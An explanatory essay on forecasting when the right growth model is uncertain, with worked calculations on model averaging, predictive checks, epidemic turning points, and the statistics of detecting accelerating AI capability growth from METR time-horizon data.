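Here d(θ) measures how far θ is from the truth. It is the average amount per observation by which the log probability under θ falls short of the log probability under the true process, and d* is its smallest value among the candidates. (The ratio in the paper's definition of d is inverted, which would favour the worst candidate.) In the example, d is the squared gap between the rates divided by twice the variance, which gives 0.036 for 2% and 0.080 for 4%, so the odds in favour of 2% grow by about 4.5% with each year of data. This growth depends only on the difference between the two values of d, so it would continue even if both candidates were far from the truth.

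The candidate that is least wrong on this measure may not have accurate parameter values or give the best forecasts, and the posterior may not converge on one candidate. If the true rate were 3%, halfway between the two candidates' rates, both would be equally wrong. Random variation over a century would still produce odds above 100 to 1 in favour of one of them about half the time, and later data could reverse the result.

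The forecaster could add a "none of the above" hypothesis, but would then have to specify how probable the historical record is under it. Gelman and Shalizi point out that adding this hypothesis can change the posterior substantially. Draper raises the same difficulty for forecasts, because nobody knows how much probability to give the hypothesis or how to divide that probability among outcomes.

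### Averaging over more models

Draper responds by including more structures and averaging over them, so that the posterior is less likely to concentrate on one wrong curve. The Stanford group's range of $27 to $51 for the 1986 price of oil came from ten models under a single scenario. Draper added the other eleven scenarios. He gave the reference scenario a weight of 32% and the others 8% or 4% each, with less for scenarios that needed several unusual conditions at once. He also gave each forecast a random error with a standard deviation of 25%, because the group hadn't estimated any forecast error.

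The new 90% interval ran from $20 to $92, three times as wide as before. The actual price of about $13 was still below the first percentile, $14. The interval widened mostly upwards, because two scenarios in which OPEC suddenly lost production capacity had average forecasts of $82 and $121. The scenario with the lowest average forecast, $29, had a weight of only 4%. Draper argues that the wider distribution would at least have led governments and companies to hedge more, since $13 no longer looked impossible. He chose the weights and the size of the error after the price was known, though he reports that other sets of weights led to similar conclusions.

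Averaging also helps when several curves fit the same record. Draper studied the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed. The forecast launch temperature was 31°F, but none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. He compared six models of how temperature affects damage to the seals. Five of them almost coincided over the observed temperatures but diverged at 31°F. An earlier analysis had used one of these five and put the probability of damage to a joint's primary seal between 50% and 100%, with 90% credibility. Averaging over all six models widened that range to between 33% and 100%. The data reduced the probability of the sixth model, in which temperature had no effect, from one sixth to 0.5%. Some participants in the launch decision had favoured that view.

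Nobody can average over every possible model. Draper gives the example of ten yes-or-no observations. A model of them assigns a probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences, so the space of models has 1,023 dimensions, and ten observations cannot show which parts of it are plausible. Forecasters therefore have to give most models a probability of zero. Draper suggests adding models that would have a high posterior probability and give substantially different forecasts. For the town, a hyperbola meets both conditions, whereas a second exponential with almost the same growth rate would add very little.

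Gelman and Shalizi would rather build one larger model that contains the rivals as special cases than assign probabilities to each. For the town, that model could be

dN/dt = a × N^(1 + B) × (1 − N/M)

The exponential (B = 0, no ceiling M), the hyperbola (B = 1, no ceiling) and the logistic (B = 0, with a ceiling) are special cases of the larger model, which also contains the curves in between. The forecaster therefore doesn't have to choose among three extremes, but still needs a prior on B and M, and the five censuses provide little information about either. Gelman and Shalizi add that expanding a model to cover everything compatible with prior knowledge would make it impossible to use or interpret.

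### Checking the fitted model

Because no set of candidates is complete, Gelman and Shalizi want researchers to test a fitted model even when they have no other model to replace it. They recommend posterior predictive checks, in which the researcher draws parameter values from the posterior, uses them to simulate records as long as the real one, and looks for ways the real record differs from the simulated ones. The comparison can use a graph or a single number, such as average growth.

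In the population example, such a check would expose the error even though the forecaster never considered 2.8% growth as a candidate. After 200 years, the posterior gives 2% growth a probability of 99.99%, but only about 2 in 10,000 records simulated from that posterior average 2.8% growth or more. A three-sigma test of the average would have ruled out both candidate rates after 127 years.

Gelman and colleagues used this approach to study how income affects voting in American states. Their first model let some states be more Republican than others but gave income the same effect everywhere. Graphs showed that this model didn't fit the survey data. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

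A check can miss an error because the model was already fitted to the same record. If the forecaster had let the growth rate take any value, the best fit would have been 2.8%, and a check of average growth would have passed whether or not growth was speeding up. Comparing growth in the two halves of the record would have been a better test. A pass is informative only if the check would probably have caught the error in question, and Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge a continuing dispute over whether posterior predictive checks are powerful enough. But enough data will reveal faults in any model, so the researcher has to judge which ones matter for the forecast. A commentary on Gelman's approach in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) notes that Gelman himself considers its philosophy underdeveloped.

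A predictive check against the five censuses cannot distinguish among the town's three forecasts either, because all three curves can produce counts like those observed.

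## One record, several forecasts: a worked calculation

An invented index is exactly 1 in year 0 and is measured at 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 in years 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The forecaster wants to know the index's underlying value in year 20. Because the record has no irregularities, it is easier to see how much each choice widens the forecast.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let L be the base-2 logarithm of the index, so that one unit is one doubling and the readings become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each reading has a standard error of 0.25 doublings, so the index is typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.2. Where a calculation needs a distribution, the errors are assumed to be independent and to follow a bell curve.

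### Fitting an exponential

An exponential has the form L = at, where a is the number of doublings per year. Least squares gives

a = Σ(t × L) / Σt² = 110 / 220 = 0.5

The index doubles every two years, so L is 10 in year 20 and the forecast is 1,024.

*Data analysis recipes* (Hogg, Bovy and Lang, 2010) gives the standard formula for the uncertainty of a fit like this. With one parameter and equal errors, it reduces to 0.25 / √220, or 0.0169 doublings per year, which amounts to 0.337 doublings after 20 years. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far, or 0.66 doublings, either way, so the index should be between about 650 and 1,600.

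A Bayesian who is certain that growth is exponential gets the same interval. *Bayesian regression* (2017) covers the case of a known error size and an uninformative prior, such as a flat one that gives every value of *a* the same density. The posterior is then a bell curve centred on the least-squares estimate, with the same variance as that estimate.

The interval is for the underlying index, and a reading taken in year 20 would have its own error as well. *Learning about probabilistic inference and forecasting by playing with multivariate normal distributions* (2015) combines the two errors by adding their squares. Here that gives √(0.337² + 0.25²) = 0.42 doublings, and an interval of about 580 to 1,800 for the reading.

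### Ruling out curves

Suppose the forecaster instead discards every exponential that misses any reading by more than 0.5 doublings, which is two standard errors. *Power and beauty of interval methods* says this kind of fitting aims to find the possible values of the parameters, not the most likely ones. An exponential misses later readings by more, so the reading in year 10 sets the limit. The remaining values of *a* range from 0.45 to 0.55, and the forecasts range from 2⁹ to 2¹¹, or 512 to 2,048.

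Now let the curve bend:

L = at + bt²

Growth is superexponential if b is positive and slows if b is negative. The forecaster adds the rule that the index must not decline before year 20.

The highest surviving curve has a = 0.258 and b = 0.0292. It passes half a doubling below the year 4 reading and half a doubling above the year 10 reading. Its doubling time falls from 3.9 years at the start to 0.7 years in year 20, when the index reaches about 117,000.

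Two small misses can change the forecast this much because extrapolation multiplies them. For any curve of this form,

L in year 20 = 10 + 5.33 × (miss in year 10) − 8.33 × (miss in year 4)

where a miss is the curve's value minus the reading. Misses of +0.5 and −0.5 add 6.83 doublings to the forecast.

The lowest curve that passes every test has a = 0.6 and b = −0.015. It misses the year 10 reading by half a doubling and stops growing exactly in year 20, when the index is 64. This lower bound depends on the rule against decline. Without that rule, a curve that peaks at about 26 near year 13 and falls to 9 by year 20 would also pass.

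Halving the tolerance to 0.25 doublings leaves forecasts from about 96 to 10,900. The rule against decline then has no effect, because no surviving curve declines before year 20.

### Updating by Bayes

With flat priors on both a and b, the forecast for L is still 10, but its standard deviation rises from 0.337 to 1.96 doublings. The 95% interval extends 3.84 doublings either way, from about 71 to 14,700. This calculation gives a 2.7% probability to curves that decline before year 20. Removing them would raise the lower end to about 110 and hardly change the upper end.

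The uncertainties in a and b have a correlation of −0.97, because a curve that starts more slowly has to bend upwards to match the later readings. Hogg and colleagues call it a mistake to ignore such correlations. Treating the uncertainties as independent here would give a much wider interval, about 8 to 127,000.

Flat priors treat b = 0 as one value among infinitely many, with no probability of its own. Another forecaster might think that growth could well be exactly exponential and give even odds to two hypotheses. Under the first, b is zero. Under the second, b has a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.03. The record updates these odds. Trotta (2008), in *Applications of Bayesian model selection to cosmological parameters*, gives a formula for comparing a model with a simpler version of itself. When the best estimate of the extra parameter is exactly the simpler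 model's value, as here, the odds in favour of the simpler model are

√(1 + (s/σ)²)

where s is the standard deviation of the prior, 0.03, and σ is the standard error with which the record measures b, 0.0082. The result is 3.8 to 1 in favour of b = 0, or a probability of 79%. On the scale that Trotta uses, this is "positive evidence", and "moderate evidence" starts at about 12 to 1.

The forecast is then a mixture of the two models' forecasts, weighted by the models' posterior probabilities. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes this as the formal Bayesian response to uncertainty about the model. The exponential model has a weight of 79%, and its forecasts almost always fall within one doubling of 10. The model with a bend has a weight of 21% and a standard deviation of 1.89 doublings, so it produces nearly all the extreme forecasts. The 95% interval for the mixture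 is about 220 to 4,800.

| Method | Forecast range for year 20 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting exponential, 95% interval | 650 to 1,600 | 2.5 |
| Surviving exponentials, tolerance 0.5 | 512 to 2,048 | 4 |
| Survivors with a bend allowed, tolerance 0.5 | 64 to 117,000 | 1,800 |
| Survivors with a bend allowed, tolerance 0.25 | 96 to 10,900 | 110 |
| Bayes, flat priors on a and b, 95% interval | 71 to 14,700 | 200 |
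| Bayes, even odds on b = 0, 95% interval | 220 to 4,800 | 22 |

### Which assumption produces each width

Allowing the growth curve to bend widens the forecast range more than switching from fitting to ruling out does. When only exponentials are considered, ruling out gives a range less than twice as wide as the fitted interval, with width measured as the ratio of the upper end to the lower end. It is wider because the test depends only on the reading in year 10, while the fit uses all five readings. Allowing a bend multiplies the ratio by about 80 with flat priors and by more than 400 with a tolerance of 0.5.

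Real records show a similar effect over shorter extrapolations. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) extends several fitted trends in global temperature to the end of 2050. A straight line gives a temperature 1.70 to 1.89 °C above the baseline. Adding a squared term gives 2.18 to 2.38 °C, so the two ranges don't overlap.

If the forecaster adds a t³ term to the squared one, with a flat prior on its size, the 95% interval extends almost 23 doublings in either direction, a factor of about seven million. Five readings do not constrain three parameters enough for a useful forecast of year 20. The ranges in the table are narrower because every candidate is a straight line or a parabola in L.

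The forecast range depends on the tolerance. The usual threshold in history matching, three standard errors, would be a tolerance of 0.75 doublings and give a range from 51 to about 1.2 million. A tighter tolerance gives a more useful range but is more likely to reject the true curve. The true curve passes all five tests in 99% of records at a tolerance of 0.75, 79% at 0.5, and only 15% at 0.25. The range of 96 to 10,900 therefore comes from a test that would usually reject the true curve, although a neighbouring curve with a similar forecast might pass.

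The last two rows both allow the bend and fix the errors, so the difference between them comes from the prior on b. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) describes a case in which a flat prior amounts to a strong claim that an effect can be large. A survey of about 3,000 people suggested that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have girls, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Under a flat prior, there is a 50% chance that the true difference exceeds 8 points. Yet the proportion of girls differs by only about half a point between, for example, white and black Americans. With a normal prior whose standard deviation is half a point, the estimate falls to 0.2 points.

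For the index, flat priors imply a 50% chance that the value in year 20 will differ from 1,024 by a factor of more than 2.5 in either direction. A forecaster who finds that absurd for this process has information about b and should put it into the prior. But if that spread seems reasonable, the forecaster should not accept the narrower mixture just because it looks more informative.

The mixture's width also depends on the standard deviation of 0.03, and in an unexpected direction.

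| Standard deviation of the prior on b | Odds in favour of b = 0 | 95% interval for year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6 to 1 | 200 to 5,100 |
| 0.03 | 3.8 to 1 | 220 to 4,800 |
| 0.1 | 12 to 1 | 520 to 2,000 |

A forecaster who thinks much larger bends are possible ends up with a narrower forecast, because a wider prior lowers the weight of the whole bend hypothesis, as it did with the town's growth rates. Trotta notes that when observations confirm the simpler model's prediction, the choice of prior determines the odds. In one of Trotta's cosmological comparisons, the odds were about 2,000 to 1 against an extra component in the early universe, but they depended strongly on the prior.

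The interval also depends on the even odds between a bend and no bend. If the forecaster had thought a bend nine times as likely as no bend, again with a standard deviation of 0.03, the 95% interval would be about 96 to 10,900.

Whatever the prior, data can only show how well the models in a mixture match the period observed. *Does Bayesian Model Averaging improve polynomial extrapolations* (2021) tested mixtures of polynomials on two artificial problems. The mixture usually forecast better than an arbitrarily chosen polynomial, though it diluted the prediction of a correct one. But its weights, like AIC scores, came only from the region with data. The odds of 3.8 to 1 likewise compare how well the two hypotheses predicted years 0 to 10, so they give no information about a bend that begins in year 12.

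### Why survivor bounds are not credible intervals

The surviving exponentials give bounds of 512 and 2,048, but the forecaster needs a prior and an error distribution to calculate the probability that the underlying index falls between them. That probability is 99.7% if growth is certainly exponential, 87% under the mixture, and 39% with flat priors on a and b.

Benavoli and Piga (2015) explain in *A probabilistic interpretation of set-membership filtering* that a set of allowed values means only that all the probability lies inside the set. Infinitely many distributions satisfy that condition, including one that puts all the probability on the highest value in the set and another that puts it all on the lowest. With the bend allowed and a tolerance of 0.5, the expected index could therefore be anywhere from 64 to 117,000, and the probability that the index exceeds 4,096 could be anything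 from 0 to 1.

Spreading the probability evenly gives different results depending on which quantity we spread it over, as it did for the new settlement's growth. Weighting every surviving pair of a and b equally gives a 95% interval of about 100 to 46,000, while weighting every value of the index between the bounds equally gives about 3,000 to 114,000.

Survivor bounds also come from the most extreme curves, however poorly they fit. If errors are normally distributed, the record is about 600 times less probable under the highest survivor than under the straight line, but only about 13 times less probable under the lowest. Ruling out curves treats both survivors as equally possible. Bayesian updating with flat priors puts the probability of a value above 117,000 at about 1 in 4,000 and the probability of a value below 64 at 2%.

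Nuclear TALENT's *Iterative history matching*, a course text for physicists, recommends using the surviving values to summarize the region worth studying and as starting points for a Bayesian analysis. For the index, the surviving values show which forecasts a parabola can produce while staying within half a doubling of every reading. That may be enough for a decision that would be the same whether the index was 64 or 117,000, but not for pricing insurance against an index above 10,000.

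### Why a perfect fit does not justify the narrowest interval

The width of the interval from 650 to 1,600 doesn't depend on how well the exponential fits the readings, although the interval looks well supported because all five lie exactly on the curve. Hogg and colleagues point out that the standard formula uses only the dates and the stated errors, so scattered readings would have given the same width.

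Estimating the errors from the gaps between the readings and the fitted curve narrowed the town's interval, and it fails completely here. The curve-fitting routine in SciPy, a scientific library for Python, estimates errors this way by default. The readings lie exactly on the curve, so the calculated uncertainty would be zero and the interval would shrink to the single value 1,024. That certainty would be false, because the forecaster knows that the readings have a standard error of 0.25 doublings.

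Such a close fit should raise doubts about the stated errors. If the errors were independent with a standard error of 0.25, the chance that all five readings would fall within 0.05 doublings of the true values would be about 1 in 10,000. The readings may be more accurate than the forecaster thinks, or someone may have smoothed them. They may also share an error. If the measuring method overstated growth by a constant percentage each year, the readings would still lie on a straight line, but it would be too steep.

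Even if the stated errors are correct, an exact fit to one curve doesn't exclude nearby curves. With b = 0.01, the best-fitting a is 0.418. This curve stays within 0.19 doublings of every reading, less than one standard error, and it forecasts about 5,300. With b = −0.01 and a = 0.582, the misses are the same size and the forecast is about 200. The record is only about twice as probable under the straight line as under either of these curves.

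Choosing the narrowest interval therefore requires a reason to believe that b is zero, such as a mechanism that keeps the growth rate constant. More accurate readings could partly replace that reason. With a standard error of 0.043 doublings, or about 3%, the calculation with flat priors on a and b would also give 650 to 1,600. That calculation would still assume that any bend in the first ten years continues unchanged for the next ten.

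## Growth shapes that a short record cannot separate

The invented index's five readings were consistent with growth that speeds up, stays exponential or slows down. More readings might not have shown which was correct, because some growth curves stay almost identical until shortly before they diverge.

### Why a logistic curve begins as an exponential

The logistic formula was N(t) = K / (1 + e^((m − t)/T)), with its ceiling at K and its midpoint at the date m. Let x stand for e^((t − m)/T), which is close to zero long before m and equals 1 at m. Then

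N = K × x / (1 + x) = K × (x − x² + x³ − …)

While x is small, the terms after the first are negligible, so

N ≈ K × x = K × e^(−m/T) × e^(t/T)

Well below its ceiling K, a logistic curve with midpoint m and time constant T is approximately an exponential, K × e^((t−m)/T). Early data can therefore determine T and the product K × e^(−m/T), but not K and m separately. For example, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by 0.69 × T leaves the product unchanged.

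The curve falls below this exponential by exactly the fraction N/K, so the gap is 1% when the quantity is at 1% of its ceiling and 10% when it is at 10%. A forecaster who must estimate the starting level and growth rate from the same data will see an even smaller gap, because slightly different values of both can hide most of it. The table compares a logistic curve that starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 1,000 to the exponential that best fits its first seven yearly values.

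| Year | Logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 | Best-fitting exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 3.99 | 3.97 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 15.6 |
| 6 | 60.2 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 506 | 945 |
| 20 | 999 | 880,000 |

The exponential and logistic curves stay within 2% of each other up to year 6, so readings with a typical error of 2% would hardly distinguish them. By year 10, when the logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling, the exponential is almost twice as high.

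*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reports that some people trust no estimate of a ceiling made before the curve's midpoint. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) tested such estimates with about 40,000 fits to simulated data. When the data cover the first half of the curve and each value may be wrong by about 10%, the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true one with 95% confidence. This result holds only if growth is logistic.

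Modis also warns that fitted ceilings tend to be too low, because fitting programs flatten the curve as early as the data allow. Larger errors in the data make this worse. He compensates by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though this was within the expected error. The correction also depends on his judgement and doesn't show how high the ceiling could be.

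### Epidemics before their peak

The total number of cases in an epidemic often follows an S-shaped curve. New cases peak when this curve is steepest, which for a logistic is the midpoint. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, simulated epidemics with 20,000 eventual cases and fitted a generalised logistic curve to longer and longer parts of each record. The growth rate became well determined before the peak. The top of the 95% interval for the final number of cases was generally more than ten times the bottom until the data reached or came close to the peak. In noisier records, this uncertainty sometimes increased as the epidemic began to slow. They generated the data with the same formula they fitted, so a real forecaster would face further uncertainty.

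Epidemic models have a similar problem. In the standard model, each infectious person infects others at a rate β while almost everyone is still susceptible, and recovers at a rate γ, so infections initially grow at the rate β − γ. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, set β at 0.21 and γ at 0.07 per day and simulated 1,000 noisy records that ended at about the peak. The fits recovered the difference, 0.14, reliably, because errors in β and γ mostly cancelled out. But estimates of the ratio β/γ, the number of people each case infects at the start, ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, when the true value was 3. In this model, 76% of the population eventually catches the disease at the lowest estimate and 99% at the highest.

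Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, measured how quickly a forecaster learns an outbreak's growth rate and final size. In their main example, five days of data made the true growth rate more than 25 times as probable as it was under the prior. The forecaster learned much less about the final size, even after the peak.

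Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether anyone could forecast the turning point of an epidemic while cases were still rising. Their abstract begins "No, they can't." They added lockdowns to the standard model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q per day, and confined people leave it at a rate p. Infected people recover or die at a combined rate d. While only a small share of the population has caught the disease, the number of active cases grows at the rate

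g(t) = β × (p + q × e^(−(p + q)t)) / (p + q) − d

where t is the number of days since the lockdown began. The growth rate starts at β − d and falls towards β × p / (p + q) − d. If this final rate is negative, cases peak and then decline. If it is positive, cases keep rising more slowly until the epidemic runs out of susceptible people. The curve bends downwards in both cases, so a visible slowdown doesn't show that the lockdown will succeed.

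The median values from their fit to Spanish data were β = 0.425, q = 0.062, p = 0.007 and d = 0.021. With these values, the growth rate falls from 0.404 to 0.022 per day and never becomes negative. If p were 0.002, cases would peak about two months after the lockdown began. But 18 days into the lockdown, the two curves would differ by only 7%.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish cases up to 29 March 2020, 18 days after schools and universities closed. The 95% band ranged from cases levelling off to continued exponential growth. The model gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Cases did peak, on about 18 April. The peak doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because an outcome with a 26% chance is not surprising. Spain also closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, which changed the conditions the forecast assumed.

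Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. When Castro and colleagues fitted the model to simulated data without noise, the range of possible futures still widened quickly. In principle, perfect data from a known model would determine its parameters, but the fitting method still allowed for errors of unknown size, and very small differences in the parameters changed the outcome. The end of the epidemic was also hard to predict. Three weeks after the peak, the forecast date for active cases to fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

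A forecaster who fitted only logistic curves would have predicted a peak with certainty, because every logistic curve levels off. Castro and colleagues object to such models for this reason, since they cannot represent an epidemic that slows but keeps growing.

Turning points can be hard to recognise even after they happen. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted S-shaped curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto and could detect its three turning points only 5 to 10 days after they occurred. One came on 24 May. With data up to 25 May, the estimated maximum was 223 cases (range 200 to 247). The estimate rose to 271 by 29 May and had settled at about 249 by 6 June, just outside the first range.

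### Telling acceleration from steady growth

The early part of an accelerating curve can also look exponential. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how long an ideal observer would need to tell the two apart. They model AI systems that help to improve AI as a series of separate improvements, each of which multiplies capability A by the same factor, 1 + h. Improvements arrive at random, at an average rate proportional to A^ε. If ε is zero, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential on average. If ε is positive, each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by

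ℓ = ε × log(1 + h)

and A reaches infinity at a finite date, the "singularity". For illustration, the researchers use ε = 0.39, which comes from another group's central estimates. If each improvement doubles capability, ℓ is 0.27. The expected wait for the next improvement then falls from 4.5 months to 3.4, then 2.6 and so on, and all the waits add up to 19.0 months.

The observer records the arrival time of each improvement and decides once, after n of them, whether the rate is constant or rising by ℓ each time. To keep the chance of error at or below a chosen level in both cases, the observer needs about

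n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

improvements, where z is the normal quantile for that level, or 1.645 for an error rate of 5%.

The cube root appears because later waiting times contain much more evidence than early ones. After k improvements, the logarithms of the two possible rates differ by kℓ, and the evidence in the next waiting time is proportional to the square of that difference. The sum of k² over n improvements is about n³/3, so the total evidence grows as ℓ²n³. More precisely, when ℓ is small, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is roughly normal. Its mean is ℓ²n³/6 in favour of the true hypothesis, and its variance is ℓ²n³/3. The observer chooses wrongly if this quantity falls on the wrong side of zero, so its mean has to be z standard deviations from zero:

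ℓ²n³/6 = z × √(ℓ²n³/3), which gives n³ = 12z²/ℓ²

If ℓ is ten times smaller, the observer therefore needs only 4.6 times as many improvements.

For an error rate of 5% and ℓ = 0.27, the formula gives 3.19 × 2.39 = 7.6, or about eight improvements. An exact calculation gives nine, because ℓ is not very small and the error rate after eight is still 6.4%. On average, the ninth improvement arrives after 17.3 months, which leaves 1.7 months, or 8.8% of the expected 19.0 months to the singularity.

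The time left depends strongly on the size of the improvements. All rows in the table use the same ε and the same initial pace of progress.

| Gain in capability per improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to decision | Average time left | Share of expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 33% |
| 100% (doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 8.8% |
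| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 1.1% |

If progress consists of many small improvements, the observer can detect acceleration while most of the time remains. But there is no direct measurement of how large one improvement is.

Li and colleagues deliberately made the task as easy as possible. The observer sees every improvement as it arrives, and knows the initial rate and the exact value of ℓ that acceleration would produce. Any acceleration starts at the beginning of the record. Real observers see papers, experiments and product releases, and don't know when acceleration might begin. The researchers expect, but have not proved, that an observer who doesn't know the initial rate needs about 1.59 times as many improvements. For doublings, that would be about 14 instead of nine, with only 2% of the expected time left. If ℓ is also unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no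 fixed number of improvements is enough. Checking for acceleration after every improvement, instead of once, would require a stricter test to avoid false alarms.

### A median of 17 months and an infinite mean

These results assume a known growth exponent ε. In a version of the model without randomness, the time to the singularity is

T = 1 / (ε × g)

where g is the initial growth rate, 0.154 per month in the example. As ε approaches zero, the threshold for explosive growth, T increases without limit. The wait exceeds t only if ε is between 0 and 1/(gt). If the probability density of ε near zero is roughly constant, at a value π₀ above zero, the probability of landing in that narrow range is about

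π₀ / (g × t)

Doubling t halves this probability, so the distribution's tail falls as 1/t. The mean is therefore infinite, even if we consider only positive values of ε, for which the singularity is certain. Li and colleagues prove that the same tail appears when improvements arrive at random.

The researchers illustrate the result with a published estimate of r, the returns to AI research. Growth can be explosive only if r is above 1. The 90% credible interval for r is 0.727 to 2.094, and a log-normal distribution that matches this interval gives a 74% probability that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15.0% chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7.4% chance that it exceeds ten. They stress that these figures follow from the chosen prior and are not a forecast.

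The 7.4% comes entirely from values of r between 1 and about 1.05, and the upper end of the published interval has little effect on it. A forecaster estimating how long the wait might be should therefore examine the probability near the threshold, where a small change in r changes the wait by years.

Reporting only the median would hide most of this uncertainty. If r is above 1, the same distribution gives a 90% interval of about 5 months to nearly 15 years. When ε is known to be 0.39 and each improvement doubles capability, the 90% interval is only 9.7 to 31.9 months. "17 months, give or take a year" would describe neither interval. Forecasters should therefore state whether an interval includes uncertainty about the exponent, and give the probability of waits beyond a few stated dates.

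It should also give the probability that the event never happens. The median of 17.3 months leaves out the 26% probability that r is 1 or lower. If we count "never" as longer than any wait, the median rises to about 27 months.

The mean wait is infinite, so it is no use as a forecast. Simulating waits and cutting them off at some maximum gives a finite average, but each tenfold increase in the maximum adds about 20 months to it. The infinite mean also depends on growth following the same rule indefinitely, which nobody expects over centuries. The median and the probability of waiting more than ten years depend much less on the distant future.

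### Evidence from outside the series

A known physical limit can exclude some growth curves before the series bends, but only if the limit is close enough. Karami and colleagues also studied the 1918 influenza epidemic in San Francisco, which had at least 28,000 recorded cases in a population of about 550,000. The number of people who fell ill could not exceed the population, but the population was almost twenty times the number of recorded cases. The researchers instead used the total from the whole epidemic to restrict the final size to between 28,310 and 30,000. That made the other parameters easier to estimate, but a forecaster in 1918 would not have had this total until the epidemic was over.

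Seasons can provide a limit that forecasters know in advance. In Brazil, the number of mosquitoes that spread the Zika virus falls to a low level from May each year. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* concluded that the 2015–16 outbreak would probably reach its turning point before May 2016. When the researchers fixed the turning point at an assumed date, their estimates of the outbreak's final size converged as they added data. The closer the assumed date was to the real one, the closer their estimate was to the estimate from the full record.

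Researchers can also measure part of the mechanism separately. In the simulated epidemics of Melikechi and colleagues, early cases fixed β − γ at 0.14 per day, but β/γ could be anywhere from 1.9 to 5.0. If doctors found that patients stayed infectious for 12 to 17 days on average, that range would narrow to between 2.7 and 3.4, because β/γ equals 1 plus 0.14 times the number of infectious days. Castro and colleagues suggest using mobile phone locations to estimate how many people leave confinement. They warn that a simplified model may need a different value from the one measured, because its parameters partly make up for what the model leaves out.

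For AI that improves AI, one such measurement is the time between an improvement and its use in further research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that capability cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the time for each cycle of improvement shrinks towards zero. Li and colleagues find that any fixed delay in deployment removes this singularity from their model. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which is still much faster than exponential growth. Measuring how far developers can shorten this cycle could therefore help separate the two shapes while the capability records still look alike.

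A second data series helps when the same cause must explain both. Karami and colleagues fitted an epidemic model with an incubation period to daily new cases alone, then added the number of people currently infectious and the number who had recovered. With new cases alone, the 95% intervals for the incubation and recovery rates often spanned more than a factor of ten, and the extra series narrowed them substantially. New cases mainly show how fast the epidemic grows, and a combination of rates that matches this growth may still predict the wrong number of recoveries.

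The extra series were unusually informative because the researchers generated all of them from the same model, with independent errors. If a shortage of tests made health authorities miss both cases and recoveries, the two series would share an error, and their agreement would be weaker evidence. The narrower intervals could also miss the true value too often. Across all the models that Karami and colleagues tested, 104 estimates had narrow 95% intervals, but for 27 of them the intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time.

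## Disputed curves for AI progress

The best-known record of AI capability is a series of time horizons from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Since 2025, forecasters have drawn exponential, logistic and superexponential curves through this series, and some of these curves have already failed to match the results of newer models.

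### How METR estimates a time horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. For the remaining tasks METR relies on estimates. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. Here the curve runs over task length instead of time:

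p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β × (log h − log t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, x is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

*tdko's Shortform* (August 2025) gives METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as task lengths of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.8, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.8. At that rate, GPT-5 would succeed on a nine-hour task about 24% of the time.

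The curve averages very uneven results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would probably finish sooner.

### The doubling time since 2019

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, but the exponential fitted much better.

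In January 2026, METR revised the series in *Time Horizon 1.1*, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimating the time horizons of 14 models. The table gives the doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
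| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

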